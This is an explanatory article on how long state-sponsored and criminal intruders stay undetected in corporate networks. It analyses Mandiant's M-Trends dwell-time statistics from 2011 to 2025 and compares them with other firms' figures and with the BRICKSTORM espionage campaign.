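# Dwell times of state-sponsored intrusions in corporate networks

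## What dwell time measures and how investigators date it

Dwell time is the number of days between the first evidence of an intruder in a computer network and the intruder's detection. Most knowledge of it comes from incident-response firms, which victims hire to investigate break-ins and remove intruders. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of the Google-owned incident-response firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 and 122 days for those motivated by spying.

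Part of the gap exists because ransomware crews, criminals who encrypt or steal data and then demand payment, have to reveal themselves to get paid. State-sponsored intruders, hacking groups that work for a government or take direction or money from one, usually have no reason to do so. Most of these groups carry out espionage intrusions, break-ins meant to collect information covertly, and the longer they stay, the more they collect.

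Nobody is watching at the moment the count begins, though, so every published dwell time is a reconstruction.

### One intrusion from entry to eviction

A campaign made public in 2025 shows the usual order of events. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe break-ins at American law firms, software providers and other technology businesses by intruders they suspect of links to China. BRICKSTORM is the intruders' main backdoor, hidden software that lets them return to a system at will.

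Where investigators could reconstruct the entry, the intruders seem to have come in through edge devices, which are machines at a network's boundary, such as a firewall or the VPN gateway staff use to connect from home. In at least one case they used a flaw that had no fix yet. They then installed BRICKSTORM on an edge device to gain a foothold. The choice of device mattered because edge devices usually can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR), the software companies use on laptops and servers to record activity and flag suspicious behavior.

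The intruders then moved to VMware vCenter, the console from which a company manages its virtual servers, using passwords they had probably captured on the appliance. From there they could copy an entire server without logging in to it. In a log extract that Yoder and colleagues published, someone starts to copy a domain controller, the server that holds a network's password database, at 03:37 and deletes the copy at 04:05. Nobody switched the copy on, so its security software never ran. The intruders typically worked through one infected appliance and kept two or more others in reserve.

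They then read the email of selected people, sometimes developers and system administrators, and downloaded code repositories as ZIP files. In several cases someone had removed the backdoor before investigators arrived.

Dwell time ends when the intruder is detected. Eviction, the removal of the intruder's last means of access, can come months later and doesn't count towards it. At one victim, the intruders planted a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the company had begun its investigation, with a timer that kept the copy inactive until a set date months ahead. Kutscher (2026), announcing Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report, adds that backdoors on network appliances routinely survive both a standard clean-up and a reboot. Time to containment, the number of days until defenders have stopped the intruder from doing further harm, therefore has to be measured separately.

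A third measure is the time from entry until the intruder has what it wants, which can be very short. In its yearly review, the security firm Sophos (2026) found that intruders needed 3.4 hours to reach a victim's Active Directory server, which controls the accounts and permissions on a Windows network. The median dwell time in the review was three days, so the typical intruder reached this valuable target with more than nine tenths of the stay remaining. A short dwell time suggests that defenders were alert, but the intruder may still have had time to take data.

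### Dating the start

Mandiant currently defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker "is present" in a network before detection. In the 2018 edition of its report, according to the news site ITWeb, it counted from the "first evidence of compromise", which is the starting point investigators can actually establish.

Investigators work backwards from whatever revealed the intruder, such as a firewall that keeps contacting an unfamiliar address. They look for the earliest trace of the intruder on that machine. Often this leads to another machine from which the intruder came, and they repeat the process until they can trace the intrusion no further back.

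Logs of sign-ins and network connections are the most convenient traces because every entry is dated. File timestamps help to show when a backdoor arrived. Windows servers also keep a User Access Log of attempted connections, which often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs, according to Yoder and colleagues. If an intruder has removed other traces, old backups may be the only evidence left. The BRICKSTORM investigators found deleted copies of the backdoor in backup images. If the backup of 3 May contains a backdoor and the backup of 26 April does not, someone installed it between those dates. This dates the backdoor on only one machine, and the intruder may have spent months elsewhere in the network first.

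Dating an intrusion depends on how long the organisation keeps its logs. Mandiant reports that many organisations keep them for only 90 days to save money, and some for 360. Both periods are shorter than the average BRICKSTORM dwell time of 393 days. EDR alerts are often kept for 180 days or more, but the detailed activity records behind them typically last only 7 to 30 days. In Sophos's review, cases with logs missing because of retention doubled in a year, largely because of firewall appliances that keep records for seven days by default, and in some cases for 24 hours. Spies prefer to enter through devices like these, which often hold the least evidence for investigators.

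Some intruders also destroy evidence. Mandiant describes a suspected state-sponsored group that stayed hidden for several years. The group deleted sign-in records on Linux machines, altered file timestamps and erased its malware from disk while the program kept running in memory. Running malware only in memory works well on systems that almost never restart.

In a hypothetical case, an intruder enters a company's network on 1 March. The oldest surviving log dates from 10 April and shows the intruder already active. Staff detect the intrusion on 20 June and finish evicting the intruder on 5 July.

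| What is counted | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported dwell time | 10 April (oldest surviving evidence) | 20 June (detection) | 71 |
| True dwell time | 1 March (entry) | 20 June (detection) | 111 |
| Total time in the network | 1 March (entry) | 5 July (eviction) | 126 |

The reported figure is 40 days too short, and even a skilled investigator could not have recovered the missing days from the logs. A careful investigator who saw the intruder active on the first day of the record would write "at least 71 days". Statisticians call such a duration censored and have ways of allowing for it, but reports seldom label a published median as a minimum. Some errors make the count too long, such as when an altered timestamp makes a file look older than it is, but lost logs are common and can only shorten it. The 393-day figure for BRICKSTORM is probably too low as well, because the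 records of the first entry were gone in many of those cases.

### Who finds the intruder

The end of the dwell time is easier to date, but its meaning depends on who discovered the intrusion, which firms record as the detection source. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims discovered the intrusion themselves 52% of the time (internal detection). An outsider such as the police, a security company or an industry partner alerted them in 34% of cases (external notification). In the remaining 14%, the attacker alerted them, usually with a ransom note, which Mandiant calls adversary notification.

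These are quite different events to combine in one statistic. When a ransom note ends the dwell time, the criminals have chosen the date, so the figure measures how fast they work and has little to do with the defenders. For internal detection, Mandiant's definition requires the organisation to discover that it has an intruder, so an alert that nobody opens would presumably not end the dwell time.

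Median dwell time can rise even as detection improves, because external notifications bring old intrusions to light. In the 2018 edition, the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose to 175 days, from 102 the year before. ITWeb reported that Mandiant attributed the increase to national police forces, which had stepped up their warnings to companies and in doing so had uncovered old break-ins, many with the intruder still active.

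### Median and mean

If seven intrusions have dwell times of 3, 5, 8, 14, 30, 122 and 900 days, the median is 14 days, the middle value when the times are sorted. The mean is about 155 days, the total of 1,082 days divided by the seven cases.

Both figures are correct. The median fairly describes an ordinary case, while the mean is longer than six of the seven cases and is large mostly because of the seventh. If the longest intrusion had lasted 9,000 days instead of 900, the median would still be 14 days, but the mean would rise to about 1,312. The longest case matters most to a company worried about spies, and the median alone can't show how long it lasted.

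Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, but about 6% of intrusions had lasted more than a year before anyone noticed, and a few had lasted more than five. Ransomware and other quickly discovered break-ins make up the lower half of the distribution, so the espionage cases could double in length without changing the median.

The 122 days for espionage is a median and the 393 days for BRICKSTORM is an average, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The BRICKSTORM figure would probably be larger even if the two sets of cases were similar, because a few very long stays can raise an average well above the median.

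### Tying an intrusion to a state

Sorting cases by who was behind them requires attribution. Before linking intrusions to a government, analysts group those that seem to be the work of the same people, based on shared tools, infrastructure and habits. Google's analysts give each new cluster a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". As evidence builds up, they may merge it with another cluster or promote it to a named group, labelled APT or FIN. SecurityWeek's *Better Security Not Sole Factor for Improved Breach Detection Times*, on the 2019 edition of the Mandiant report, explains that APT refers to state-sponsored groups and FIN to organised criminals.

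Attributions to specific groups can change, and researchers sometimes disagree about them. In September 2025, Yoder and colleagues attributed the BRICKSTORM intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related clusters. Some months later, Mandiant attributed the BRICKSTORM campaign to UNC6201. Other researchers have treated UNC5221 as the group they call Silk Typhoon, but Google's analysts do not currently agree. Mandiant could not identify a motive, let alone a sponsor, for 37% of the groups it encountered in 2025.

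Investigators have less direct evidence for linking a cluster to a country. They can look at what the intruders took and when they worked. In some BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders targeted the mailboxes of people whose work touched on Chinese economic and espionage interests. They were active mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, though Yoder and colleagues offer the hours only as a tip for searching logs. Intruders can work misleading hours, and they can avoid leaving links between victims. This group never used the same control domain for two victims. Investigators therefore describe it as "suspected China-nexus", where "suspected" covers the doubt about the country and "nexus" leaves open whether the group takes orders from the government or merely serves its interests.

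Governments sometimes go further and name the culprit or bring charges. They can use intelligence that private firms lack, but they rarely publish all of it, so outsiders cannot verify the whole case. A claim that one group carried out several intrusions usually deserves more confidence than a claim about which state the group serves.

A dwell time for "espionage" is close to a figure for state-sponsored intruders, but it leaves out some who steal money for a state. The two categories overlap heavily, though private companies can also spy on competitors by hacking them, and some states hack for money. Mandiant counts six North Korean groups among the financially motivated groups of 2025 because they steal on behalf of their government. It also investigated North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities to earn revenue for the regime. Their median dwell time was also 122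 days. States can be behind ransomware too. SecurityWeek notes that the United States, Britain and Australia blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack.

### What a long stay exposes at an AI developer

For some victims, the length of an intrusion hardly matters because the intruder needs to copy the data only once. This is true of a customer database. It is also true of the weights of a finished model at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. The weights are the files of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. An intruder who does so within the first few days has already done much of the damage, however long the intrusion lasts.

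But a copied model is outdated once the developer trains a better one. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months. An intruder who stays for 14 days will see one model, at whatever stage it has reached, while one who stays for 393 days can follow three in a row and read the plans for the next while staff are still debating them. The BRICKSTORM intruders sought source code and developers' mail at technology companies. At a laboratory, this kind of material would reveal failed experiments and changes of direction, and a rival that knows which ideas failed can skip them.

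The observation window, the time during which the intruder can see anything of value, may be much shorter than the dwell time. If an intruder takes 100 days to get from a firewall to the code repository and staff detect the intrusion on day 122, the intruder has had 22 days of useful access.

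## Yearly dwell times reported by incident-response firms

The longest public record of dwell times is M-Trends, which Mandiant has published since 2010. Its global median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 days in 2025. The series covers only break-ins that Mandiant investigated, and the firm's customers changed a good deal over those years.

### How Mandiant compiles M-Trends

Each edition of *M-Trends* covers about a year of Mandiant's investigations into "targeted attack activity". The firm's staff spent more than 500,000 hours on this work in 2025. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a figure of 450,000 hours for 2024. Mandiant reports its sample size in hours, not cases, which makes it hard to judge whether a change of a few days in dwell time is meaningful.

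Mandiant's percentages imply a likely number of cases. Mandiant sorts the 2025 intrusions into six ranges of dwell time, with shares of 41.5%, 20.1%, 26.7%, 5.6%, 5.8% and 0.2%. Each share must be a whole number of cases divided by the same total, and the smallest total that reproduces all six is 412 (171, 83, 110, 23, 24 and 1 cases). Mandiant's separate breakdown by industry, with 17 categories, also adds up to 412. The same method applied to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives 443 cases for 2024. Mandiant has not confirmed either number, but two unrelated breakdowns would be unlikely to fit the same total by chance. If the numbers are right, the caseload fell by about 7% while the hours rose by about a tenth, so the hours are a poor guide to the size of the sample.

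Mandiant's reporting year has changed. In *M-Trends 2018* (2018) it ran from 1 October 2016 to 30 September 2017, so the "2017" median includes cases from the last three months of 2016. *M-Trends 2019* (2019), published by FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant at the time, kept the same pattern. The two latest editions use the calendar year, so the changeover must have produced an irregular period, an overlap or a gap at some point between 2018 and 2024. This hardly matters for a fall of 400 days, but it matters more when comparing neighbouring years that differ by a day or two.

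Mandiant assigns a case to the year of the investigation. An intruder who got in during spring 2023 and was discovered in autumn 2025 adds a dwell time of about 900 days to the 2025 figures. Each year's median therefore describes the intrusions discovered that year, many of which began earlier.

### The medians from 2011 to 2025

The table gives Mandiant's median dwell times in days. "External" combines warnings from outsiders with messages from the attackers, and the last column gives the share of intrusions that victims found on their own. Mandiant's table has no separate internal and external medians before 2015.

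| Year | All cases | Internal detection | External detection | Share found internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
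| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The overall median halved about every three years on average. The steepest yearly drop came in 2020, from 56 days to 24. The median has not fallen since 2023.

Mandiant's customers seem to have become better at noticing intruders. The median dwell time for intrusions they detected themselves fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025, and this measure excludes every case in which a ransom note was the first sign. But the kind of intruder also changed. FireEye attributed the growing share of intrusions found within 30 days in 2018 to better monitoring tools and to more ransomware and cryptominers (programs that use a victim's computers to earn cryptocurrency). Both kinds of attack tend to be discovered quickly.

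The median rose from 10 days to 11 in 2024, but Mandiant's own chart shows that it had also risen in 2017, from 99 days to 101. The download page for the 2025 edition, Washington Technology's *Mandiant M Trends Report*, is therefore wrong to describe the 2024 rise as the first since M-Trends began in 2010. Mandiant called the 2017 result "essentially unchanged" at the time, and the one-day rise in 2024 deserves the same description. The three-day rise in 2025 is the largest in the series.

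Regional medians changed much more in 2017 than the overall median did. In the Americas the median fell from 99 days to 75.5. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa it rose from 106 days to 175, which Mandiant attributed to police warnings. In Asia and the Pacific it rose from 172 days to 498, then fell to 204 the next year. Mandiant more likely had so few cases there that a handful of old intrusions moved the median by hundreds of days, since defences across a whole region don't get three times worse and then recover within two years. Regional medians from a single year are therefore weak evidence.

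### The spread behind the median

Since 2018, Mandiant has also published comparable figures for the number of intrusions in each dwell-time range. The figures here combine the two longest ranges, one to five years and five years or more.

| Year | A week or less | 8–30 days | 1–6 months | 6–12 months | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15.0% | 16.0% | 36.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| 2019 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 29.2% | 9.3% | 20.8% |
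| 2020 | 35.3% | 17.2% | 26.7% | 6.6% | 14.2% |
| 2021 | 37.4% | 17.7% | 26.2% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| 2022 | 42.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| 2023 | 43.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 17.6% | 23.9% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 41.5% | 20.1% | 26.7% | 5.6% | 6.0% |

Intrusions lasting more than a year made up about 20% of the cases in 2018 and 2019 and about 6% in 2025. FireEye reported that 21% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2017 had lasted more than 700 days, compared with 12% in 2018.

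The median is a poor guide to how these long stays change from one year to the next. The median and the share of cases above one year moved in opposite directions in three of the seven yearly changes in the table. In 2019 and 2022 the median fell while the share grew, and in 2025 the median rose while the share shrank. The last column is a better guide to whether patient intruders are staying longer, though the numbers behind it are small. By the inferred counts, 33 cases lasted more than a year in 2024 and 25 in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

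In 2025, the share of stays lasting between one week and six months rose from 41.5% to 46.8%, while the shares of the shortest and longest stays fell. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the short edition for executives, says that the firm handled enough long, well-hidden intrusions, mainly espionage and North Korean IT workers, to raise the global median dwell time. In its announcement of the results, Mandiant said that the rise probably reflected intruders' growing sophistication, particularly at evading defences. This second explanation concerns how well intruders hide rather than which intruders Mandiant encountered.

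The inferred counts don't fit either claim very well. The number of intrusions that lasted more than a week barely changed, from 243 in 2024 to 241 in 2025, while the number discovered within a week fell from 200 to 171. So the median seems to have risen mostly because Mandiant had fewer quick cases. Many of those involve ransomware, which fell from 21% of Mandiant's investigations to 13%. Mandiant's first explanation may still be partly right, since spies could have replaced other intruders among the longer cases, and a typical espionage case, at 122 days, falls in the range that grew. But the figures give little sign that intruders as a whole became better at hiding.

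Chance could also account for much of a three-day rise. If the 412 cases were a random sample from a larger pool and were ranked by dwell time, the usual margin of error for the median would be about twenty places either way. Each day of dwell time just below the 2025 median had about five cases, so twenty places come to about four days. The 2024 median of 11 days lies within that margin.

### Dwell time by detection source

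Mandiant now gives separate medians for outsiders' warnings and attackers' messages. The figures for the last two years are:

| Detection source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The victim (internal) | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outsider (external entity) | 26 days | 26 days |
| The attacker (adversary) | 5 days | 7 days |
| Outsider and attacker combined | 11 days | 25 days |

In the last row, the combined median more than doubled, from 11 days to 25, although neither of its two parts changed much. The median for victims warned by police and security firms was 26 days in both years. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports the increase without the two parts, so a reader could easily conclude that police and security firms had become much slower to warn victims.

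The attackers' notifications probably explain this. Of every 100 cases in 2025, 48 came to light externally, 34 through outsiders and 14 through attackers. The combined median was 25 days, so at most 24 of the 48 can have been shorter than that. About 17 of the outsiders' cases were shorter than their own median of 26 days. That leaves only about seven of the attackers' cases, so the other seven or so must have lasted 25 days or more, unless an unusual number of outsiders' warnings came after almost exactly 25 or 26 days. The attackers, whose median was seven days, would then fall into two groups, one that announced itself within a week and another that waited for weeks or months.

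Two campaigns that Mandiant describes fit this pattern. In the first half of 2025, criminals phoned employees and persuaded them to authorise a doctored application that gave the callers access to company data in online services. The extortion notes came only after a "significant time lapse". Other criminals broke into Oracle's business software in August and emailed their demands in September. Both groups stole data without encrypting files, so their victims did not see the usual sign of a ransomware attack.

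The external medians in the first table have the same weakness, because they combine warnings from outsiders with ransom notes. The median fell from 320 days in 2015 to 11 in 2024, but more ransom notes would have lowered it even if outsiders' warnings had come no sooner. In 2024 it was within a day of the internal median only because it included ransom notes. Without them, the cases outsiders reported had lasted more than twice as long as those that victims found themselves.

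Some of that remaining difference would exist even if outsiders were as good as victims at finding intruders. A company's own staff have the first chance to notice a break-in. Any intrusion they catch in the first week counts as a short internal case, and outsiders can report only intruders the staff have missed so far. A 9-day internal median therefore doesn't mean that a company's own team would find an intruder in nine days, because it leaves out the intrusions that outsiders reported first.

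### Other firms' medians

Other companies that investigate break-ins also publish median dwell times. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 26.5 days for 2021, 13 for 2023 and 7 for 2024, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025). Mandiant's figures for the same years were 21, 10 and 11. Both medians fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, but in 2024 Unit 42's dropped by almost half again while Mandiant's rose by a day. Either firm's figures alone are therefore an unreliable guide to whether defenders were improving that year.

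The median in Sophos's 2025 report was just two days. Most of the gap comes from Sophos's mix of customers. Its data combines incident response, where a company calls for help after finding a break-in, with managed detection and response, where the security firm's staff watch a customer's network continuously. The median was seven days for incident-response cases alone. Among monitored customers, it was three days for ransomware and one day for everything else. The overall median in Sophos's 2026 review was three days.

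A hypothetical example shows how strongly such a mixture can affect the result. Suppose a firm handles three emergency cases, in which intruders stayed for 4, 7 and 30 days, and four cases at monitored customers, in which they stayed for 1, 1, 2 and 3 days. The median is three days. The next year, the same cases recur, and the firm adds two monitored customers, where intruders stay for one and two days. The median falls to two days, even though no customer finds intruders any faster than before.

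In the Sophos figures, whether intrusions with or without ransomware last longer also depends on the service. In the emergency cases, those without ransomware lasted longer, with a median of 11.5 days against four, because no ransom note revealed them. Among monitored customers they were shorter, at one day against three. One likely reason is that monitoring staff stop some ransomware crews before they encrypt anything, and an attack stopped on the first day may be counted as an intrusion without ransomware because its purpose never became clear. The one-day median for monitored companies is therefore not evidence that monitoring finds spies within a day.

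At the other extreme, Black Hat Middle East and Africa cites an IBM study in which companies took about 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. The 181 days is an average, while the other dwell times are medians, and it covers a different set of breaches. The gap between two days and 181 is far too large to come from differences in investigators' skill.

### From one firm's cases to companies at large

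M-Trends is best suited to showing change within Mandiant's own caseload. The firm has used the median throughout and has defined dwell time in much the same way since at least 2018, so a fall from 78 days to 14 is too large to attribute to changes in method. However, changes in which companies ask for help can also affect even a steady trend. Technology companies made up 8% of the organisations that Mandiant investigated in 2017 and 17% in 2025, while the share of financial firms fell from 20% to 14.6%.

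The M-Trends series can't establish how long intruders stay in companies generally. It includes a break-in only if someone detects the intruder, the victim hires Mandiant and Mandiant regards the attack as targeted. In the 2018 edition, Mandiant acknowledged that its market position would tend to skew the figures towards companies that had learned of the intrusion from someone else, reasoning that a company that failed to notice a break-in is less likely to trust itself to investigate. A company with a capable security team may catch an intruder in two days, remove the backdoor and never call anyone. Leaving out such cases makes the published median too long as an estimate for companies at large. The series also leaves out intrusions that nobody has detected, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

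Mandiant nevertheless suggested that detection might have improved at all organisations, not only at its clients, because 62% of its 2017 cases came from companies that had found the intruder themselves. But that share could also have risen because more companies with good monitoring had begun to hire Mandiant. Later figures don't show which explanation is right, as the share fell to 37% in 2022 and rose back to 52% in 2025. Between those two years, the median dwell time for internally detected cases fell only from 13 days to 9.

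## State spies and ransomware crews compared

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time was 122 days for espionage intrusions and nine days for intrusions involving ransomware. Mandiant investigated both kinds in the same year and counted the days the same way, so differences between firms can't explain the gap. The median for all cases was 14 days, much closer to the ransomware figure.

### Ransomware medians since 2020

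Ransomware crews did not have long dwell times in any year in the table below. The medians for 2022 and 2023 come from Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024), and the 2020 median comes from SecurityWeek. Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* gives ransomware's share of the 2020 cases. All of these figures are Mandiant's.

| Year | Ransomware median | Median for all cases | Ransomware's share of cases |
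|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 days | 24 days | 25% |
| 2022 | 9 days | 16 days | 18% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 10 days | 23% |
| 2024 | 6 days | 11 days | 21% |
| 2025 | 9 days | 14 days | 13% |

For 2021, SecurityWeek (2022) reports a ransomware median of four days in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

The rise in the median ransomware dwell time from six days to nine in 2025 is weak evidence that crews have slowed down. Mandiant's percentages fit 54 ransomware cases and 358 others, which matches the total of 412 inferred from the full caseload. Of the 54, 26 were discovered within a week. If two more had been, the median would have been seven days or less. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's statement elsewhere in the same edition that ransomware operators have "collapsed" their dwell times from one year to the next.

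The 358 other cases are a poor substitute for espionage cases, although several firms publish only this division:

| Dwell time in 2025 | Ransomware cases | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8–30 days | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 1–6 months | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 6–12 months | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Over a year | 0% | 7.0% |

The two columns differ less than one might expect in the first week. They differ most among the longest stays, and none of the 25 stays above a year involved ransomware. The median for cases without ransomware was between 8 and 30 days, far below the 122 days for espionage, because these cases also include fraud, data theft and many break-ins whose purpose never became clear. Sophos's figures for emergency cases, 4 days with ransomware and 11.5 days without, have the same limitation. If Mandiant's espionage cases are typical, 11.5 days would understate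 how long spies stay by a factor of about ten.

The 122-day median may itself be somewhat too high, because Mandiant can classify a case as espionage only if it can work out the motive. An intruder whom staff remove in the first week has had little time to show an interest in particular mailboxes or documents, so Mandiant probably records some short espionage cases without a motive. Lost logs have the opposite effect and make the median too low. Mandiant doesn't publish the number of espionage cases behind the median, so the margin of error is unknown.

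### Why crews reveal themselves and spies hide

A ransomware crew earns nothing until the victim knows about the attack. It has to stay hidden while it takes over administrator accounts, copies data and destroys backups, but waiting longer than that usually adds little to the ransom and gives the victim's staff more time to stop the attack. The crew may also have to share its profits. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups offer 20% to 50% of them to whoever gets the group into a network.

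A ransomware crew ends its own dwell time when it demands payment. Attackers notified the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, compared with 14% of all cases and 10% of those without ransomware. When attackers notified the victim, the median dwell time was five days, as in 2024. Sophos's data, as reported by Black Hat Middle East and Africa, show a similar pattern. Intruders take data a median of 73 hours after the attack begins and are often detected within three hours of taking it.

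State spies, unlike ransomware crews, gain from staying in a network longer, because each day brings new email and documents. Detection ends that access and can expose tools the same group is using against other victims. Spies therefore work more slowly to trigger fewer alerts. According to Mandiant, they rely on software already in the network, use little custom malware and delete traces of their activity.

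State spies and ransomware crews can get in through the same flaw. In July 2025, Microsoft released fixes for a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing server, that several groups were exploiting. A suspected Chinese espionage group mostly used it to gain a foothold and explore the network, while a criminal group went on to deploy ransomware. When the victim finds out depends largely on what the intruders do once inside, more than on how they got in.

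The ransom demand doesn't fully explain the short dwell times, because 56% of the ransomware victims in 2025 learned of the intrusion in some other way. Their dwell times were also short, with a median of 12 days when their own staff discovered the intrusion and eight when an outsider warned them. Taking over a network quickly makes an intrusion easier to detect, and a crew that plans to reveal itself soon has less reason to be careful.

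In 2024, ransomware cases that victims discovered themselves had a median dwell time of 29 days, nearly six times the figure for cases in which the attackers announced themselves. The high median may be due to the small sample of about 28 cases. It could also reflect Mandiant's practice of counting an intrusion as ransomware-related even if it only provides access for a ransomware crew. Access that one criminal is still trying to sell to another can remain unused for weeks, and the victim receives no ransom note during that time.

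### Why a 22-second hand-off is not a dwell time

In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, one group broke in and another took over, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the first group's earliest activity and the second's fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The change is mostly due to automation. The group that breaks in now often installs its partner's software straight away, whereas it might once have advertised the access on a criminal forum.

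This figure measures speed within an attack. Dwell time continues until someone detects the intrusion, and the second group may not even use its access at once. In one case that Mandiant investigated, an employee's computer picked up a malicious program from a compromised website. About 70 minutes later, the program installed a tool belonging to a ransomware group, and after another 45 minutes the group's members began to explore the network. They went on to steal terabytes of data, destroy the backups and deploy ransomware. (Help Net Security gives 70 minutes for the whole interval before the group became active, which leaves out the second delay.)

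Faster hand-offs have had little effect on dwell times. They shorten an intrusion by about eight hours, and only in the minority of cases that involve a hand-off. The median dwell time for ransomware was nine days in both 2022 and 2025.

### How the mix of cases moves the median

Because spies and criminals have such different dwell times, a firm's overall median depends on how many of each it investigates. For example, a firm might have only criminal cases, with a median of 8 days, and espionage cases, with a median of 122 days. If the daily chance of finding a hidden intruder is constant within each group, half of the remaining criminals are found every 8 days and half of the remaining spies every 122 days.

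If *p* is the share of espionage cases, the proportion of all intruders still hidden after *t* days is:

(1 − *p*) × 2^(−*t*/8) + *p* × 2^(−*t*/122)

The overall median dwell time is the point at which half of all intrusions are still hidden. If 10% of cases are espionage, that happens after about 9.2 days, when 45% of the criminals and 95% of the spies are still hidden (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.50).

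| Share of espionage cases | Overall median | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days | 28 days |
| 20% | 11 days | 44 days |
| 30% | 13 days | 61 days |
| 50% | 24 days | 94 days |

When the espionage share rises from 10% to 30%, the median dwell time increases by four days and the mean more than doubles, even though defenders have become no slower at finding either kind of intruder.

Detection rates aren't constant. With a steady rate and a nine-day median, practically no ransomware crew would still be hidden after six months, but in 2025 two of Mandiant's 54 crews were. Intruders who stay hidden past the first few weeks are probably harder to find. The calculation is therefore more useful for the middle of the distribution than for the longest stays.

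This kind of change in the mix of cases raised the actual median in 2025 by reducing the number discovered quickly. By the inferred counts, cases discovered within a week fell by 29 from 2024, and ransomware accounts for 26 of that drop. The number among all other cases barely changed, from 148 to 145.

Mandiant's espionage percentages can't be used in the formula because they are shares of threat groups, not of cases. Groups that spy made up 16% of those Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% in 2024, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. One group can be responsible for dozens of cases or for a single one. Mandiant counts most of the North Korean IT workers, for example, as one group out of 288, though they were involved in several per cent of the investigations. Because the share of espionage groups doubled, the share of espionage cases probably rose too, but the size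 of that rise can't be calculated from these figures.

### How much of the fall since 2011 is better detection

A change in the mix of cases can't explain the whole fall in Mandiant's median dwell time from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025. The median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days, so even if every intruder in 2011 had been a spy, the fall from 416 days to 122 would need another explanation. Better detection is the obvious candidate. In 2011, victims found only 6% of the intrusions themselves and had to wait for someone else to tell them about the rest.

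The same reasoning suggests that defenders now find spies sooner too. If the 2011 cases included some quick criminal ones, the median for the rest must have been longer than 416 days. The comparison assumes that Mandiant's customers and the spies who targeted them were roughly similar in the two years, which is uncertain over such a long period.

Ransomware contributed more to some of the later drops in median dwell time. In 2020, the overall median fell by 32 days while ransomware's share of cases rose from 14% to 25%. SecurityWeek reports medians for that year of 5 days for ransomware and 45 for other cases. Assuming constant detection rates within each year and the same ransomware median in both years, the increase in ransomware explains about 8 of the 32 days if other cases are detected at the 2020 speed, or 14 if they are detected at the slower speed implied for 2019. Most of the drop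 must therefore have come from shorter dwell times in the other cases.

Mandiant has sometimes claimed more than this in its announcements. In the press release for the 2023 figures, carried by Medianet (2024), it called the fall from 16 days to 10 a "significant improvement in global cybersecurity posture", then attributed it largely to ransomware. Security Boulevard's reviewer wrote that detection had improved because the attackers had helped. By the calculation used for 2020, more and faster ransomware explains about two of the six days, or slightly more, so there was probably some real improvement as well.

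The claim that organisations were detecting attacks faster is weaker for 2021. Google Cloud (2022) made it because the median dwell time had fallen from 24 days to 21, but the median for intrusions that victims found on their own rose from 12 days to 18. The overall figure fell only because external notifications, which include ransom notes, came much earlier.

The median dwell time in cases without ransomware fell from 45 days in 2020 to no more than 30 in 2025. Intrusions lasting over a year made up 19% of all cases in 2018, but only 7% of cases without ransomware in 2025. Because the 2025 figures exclude ransomware, a growing share of short ransomware cases can't have caused either drop. Other quick crimes could have caused part of both, since thieves who demand money without encrypting anything have become more common.

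Mandiant argues that detection improved in 2025, citing the share of intrusions that victims found themselves, which rose to 52% from 43% in 2024. Ransomware made up less of the 2025 caseload, which would raise this share by itself because ransomware victims are less likely to find the intruder first. But the share also rose among ransomware cases, from 30% to 41%, and among other cases, from 47% to 53%. If those two rates had stayed the same, the drop in ransomware would have raised the overall share only to about 45%. Most of the increase therefore reflects a real change in who found the intruders. The median dwell time for internally detected cases barely changed, so victims were not finding intruders much faster.

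### North Korean IT workers

The North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false or stolen identities are neither typical spies nor typical criminals. They work for a state, but mostly to earn wages for it, and their employers give them access. Their median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days, the same as the espionage figure, and several stayed for more than a year. The match is probably a coincidence, since the two kinds of intruder stay hidden in different ways.

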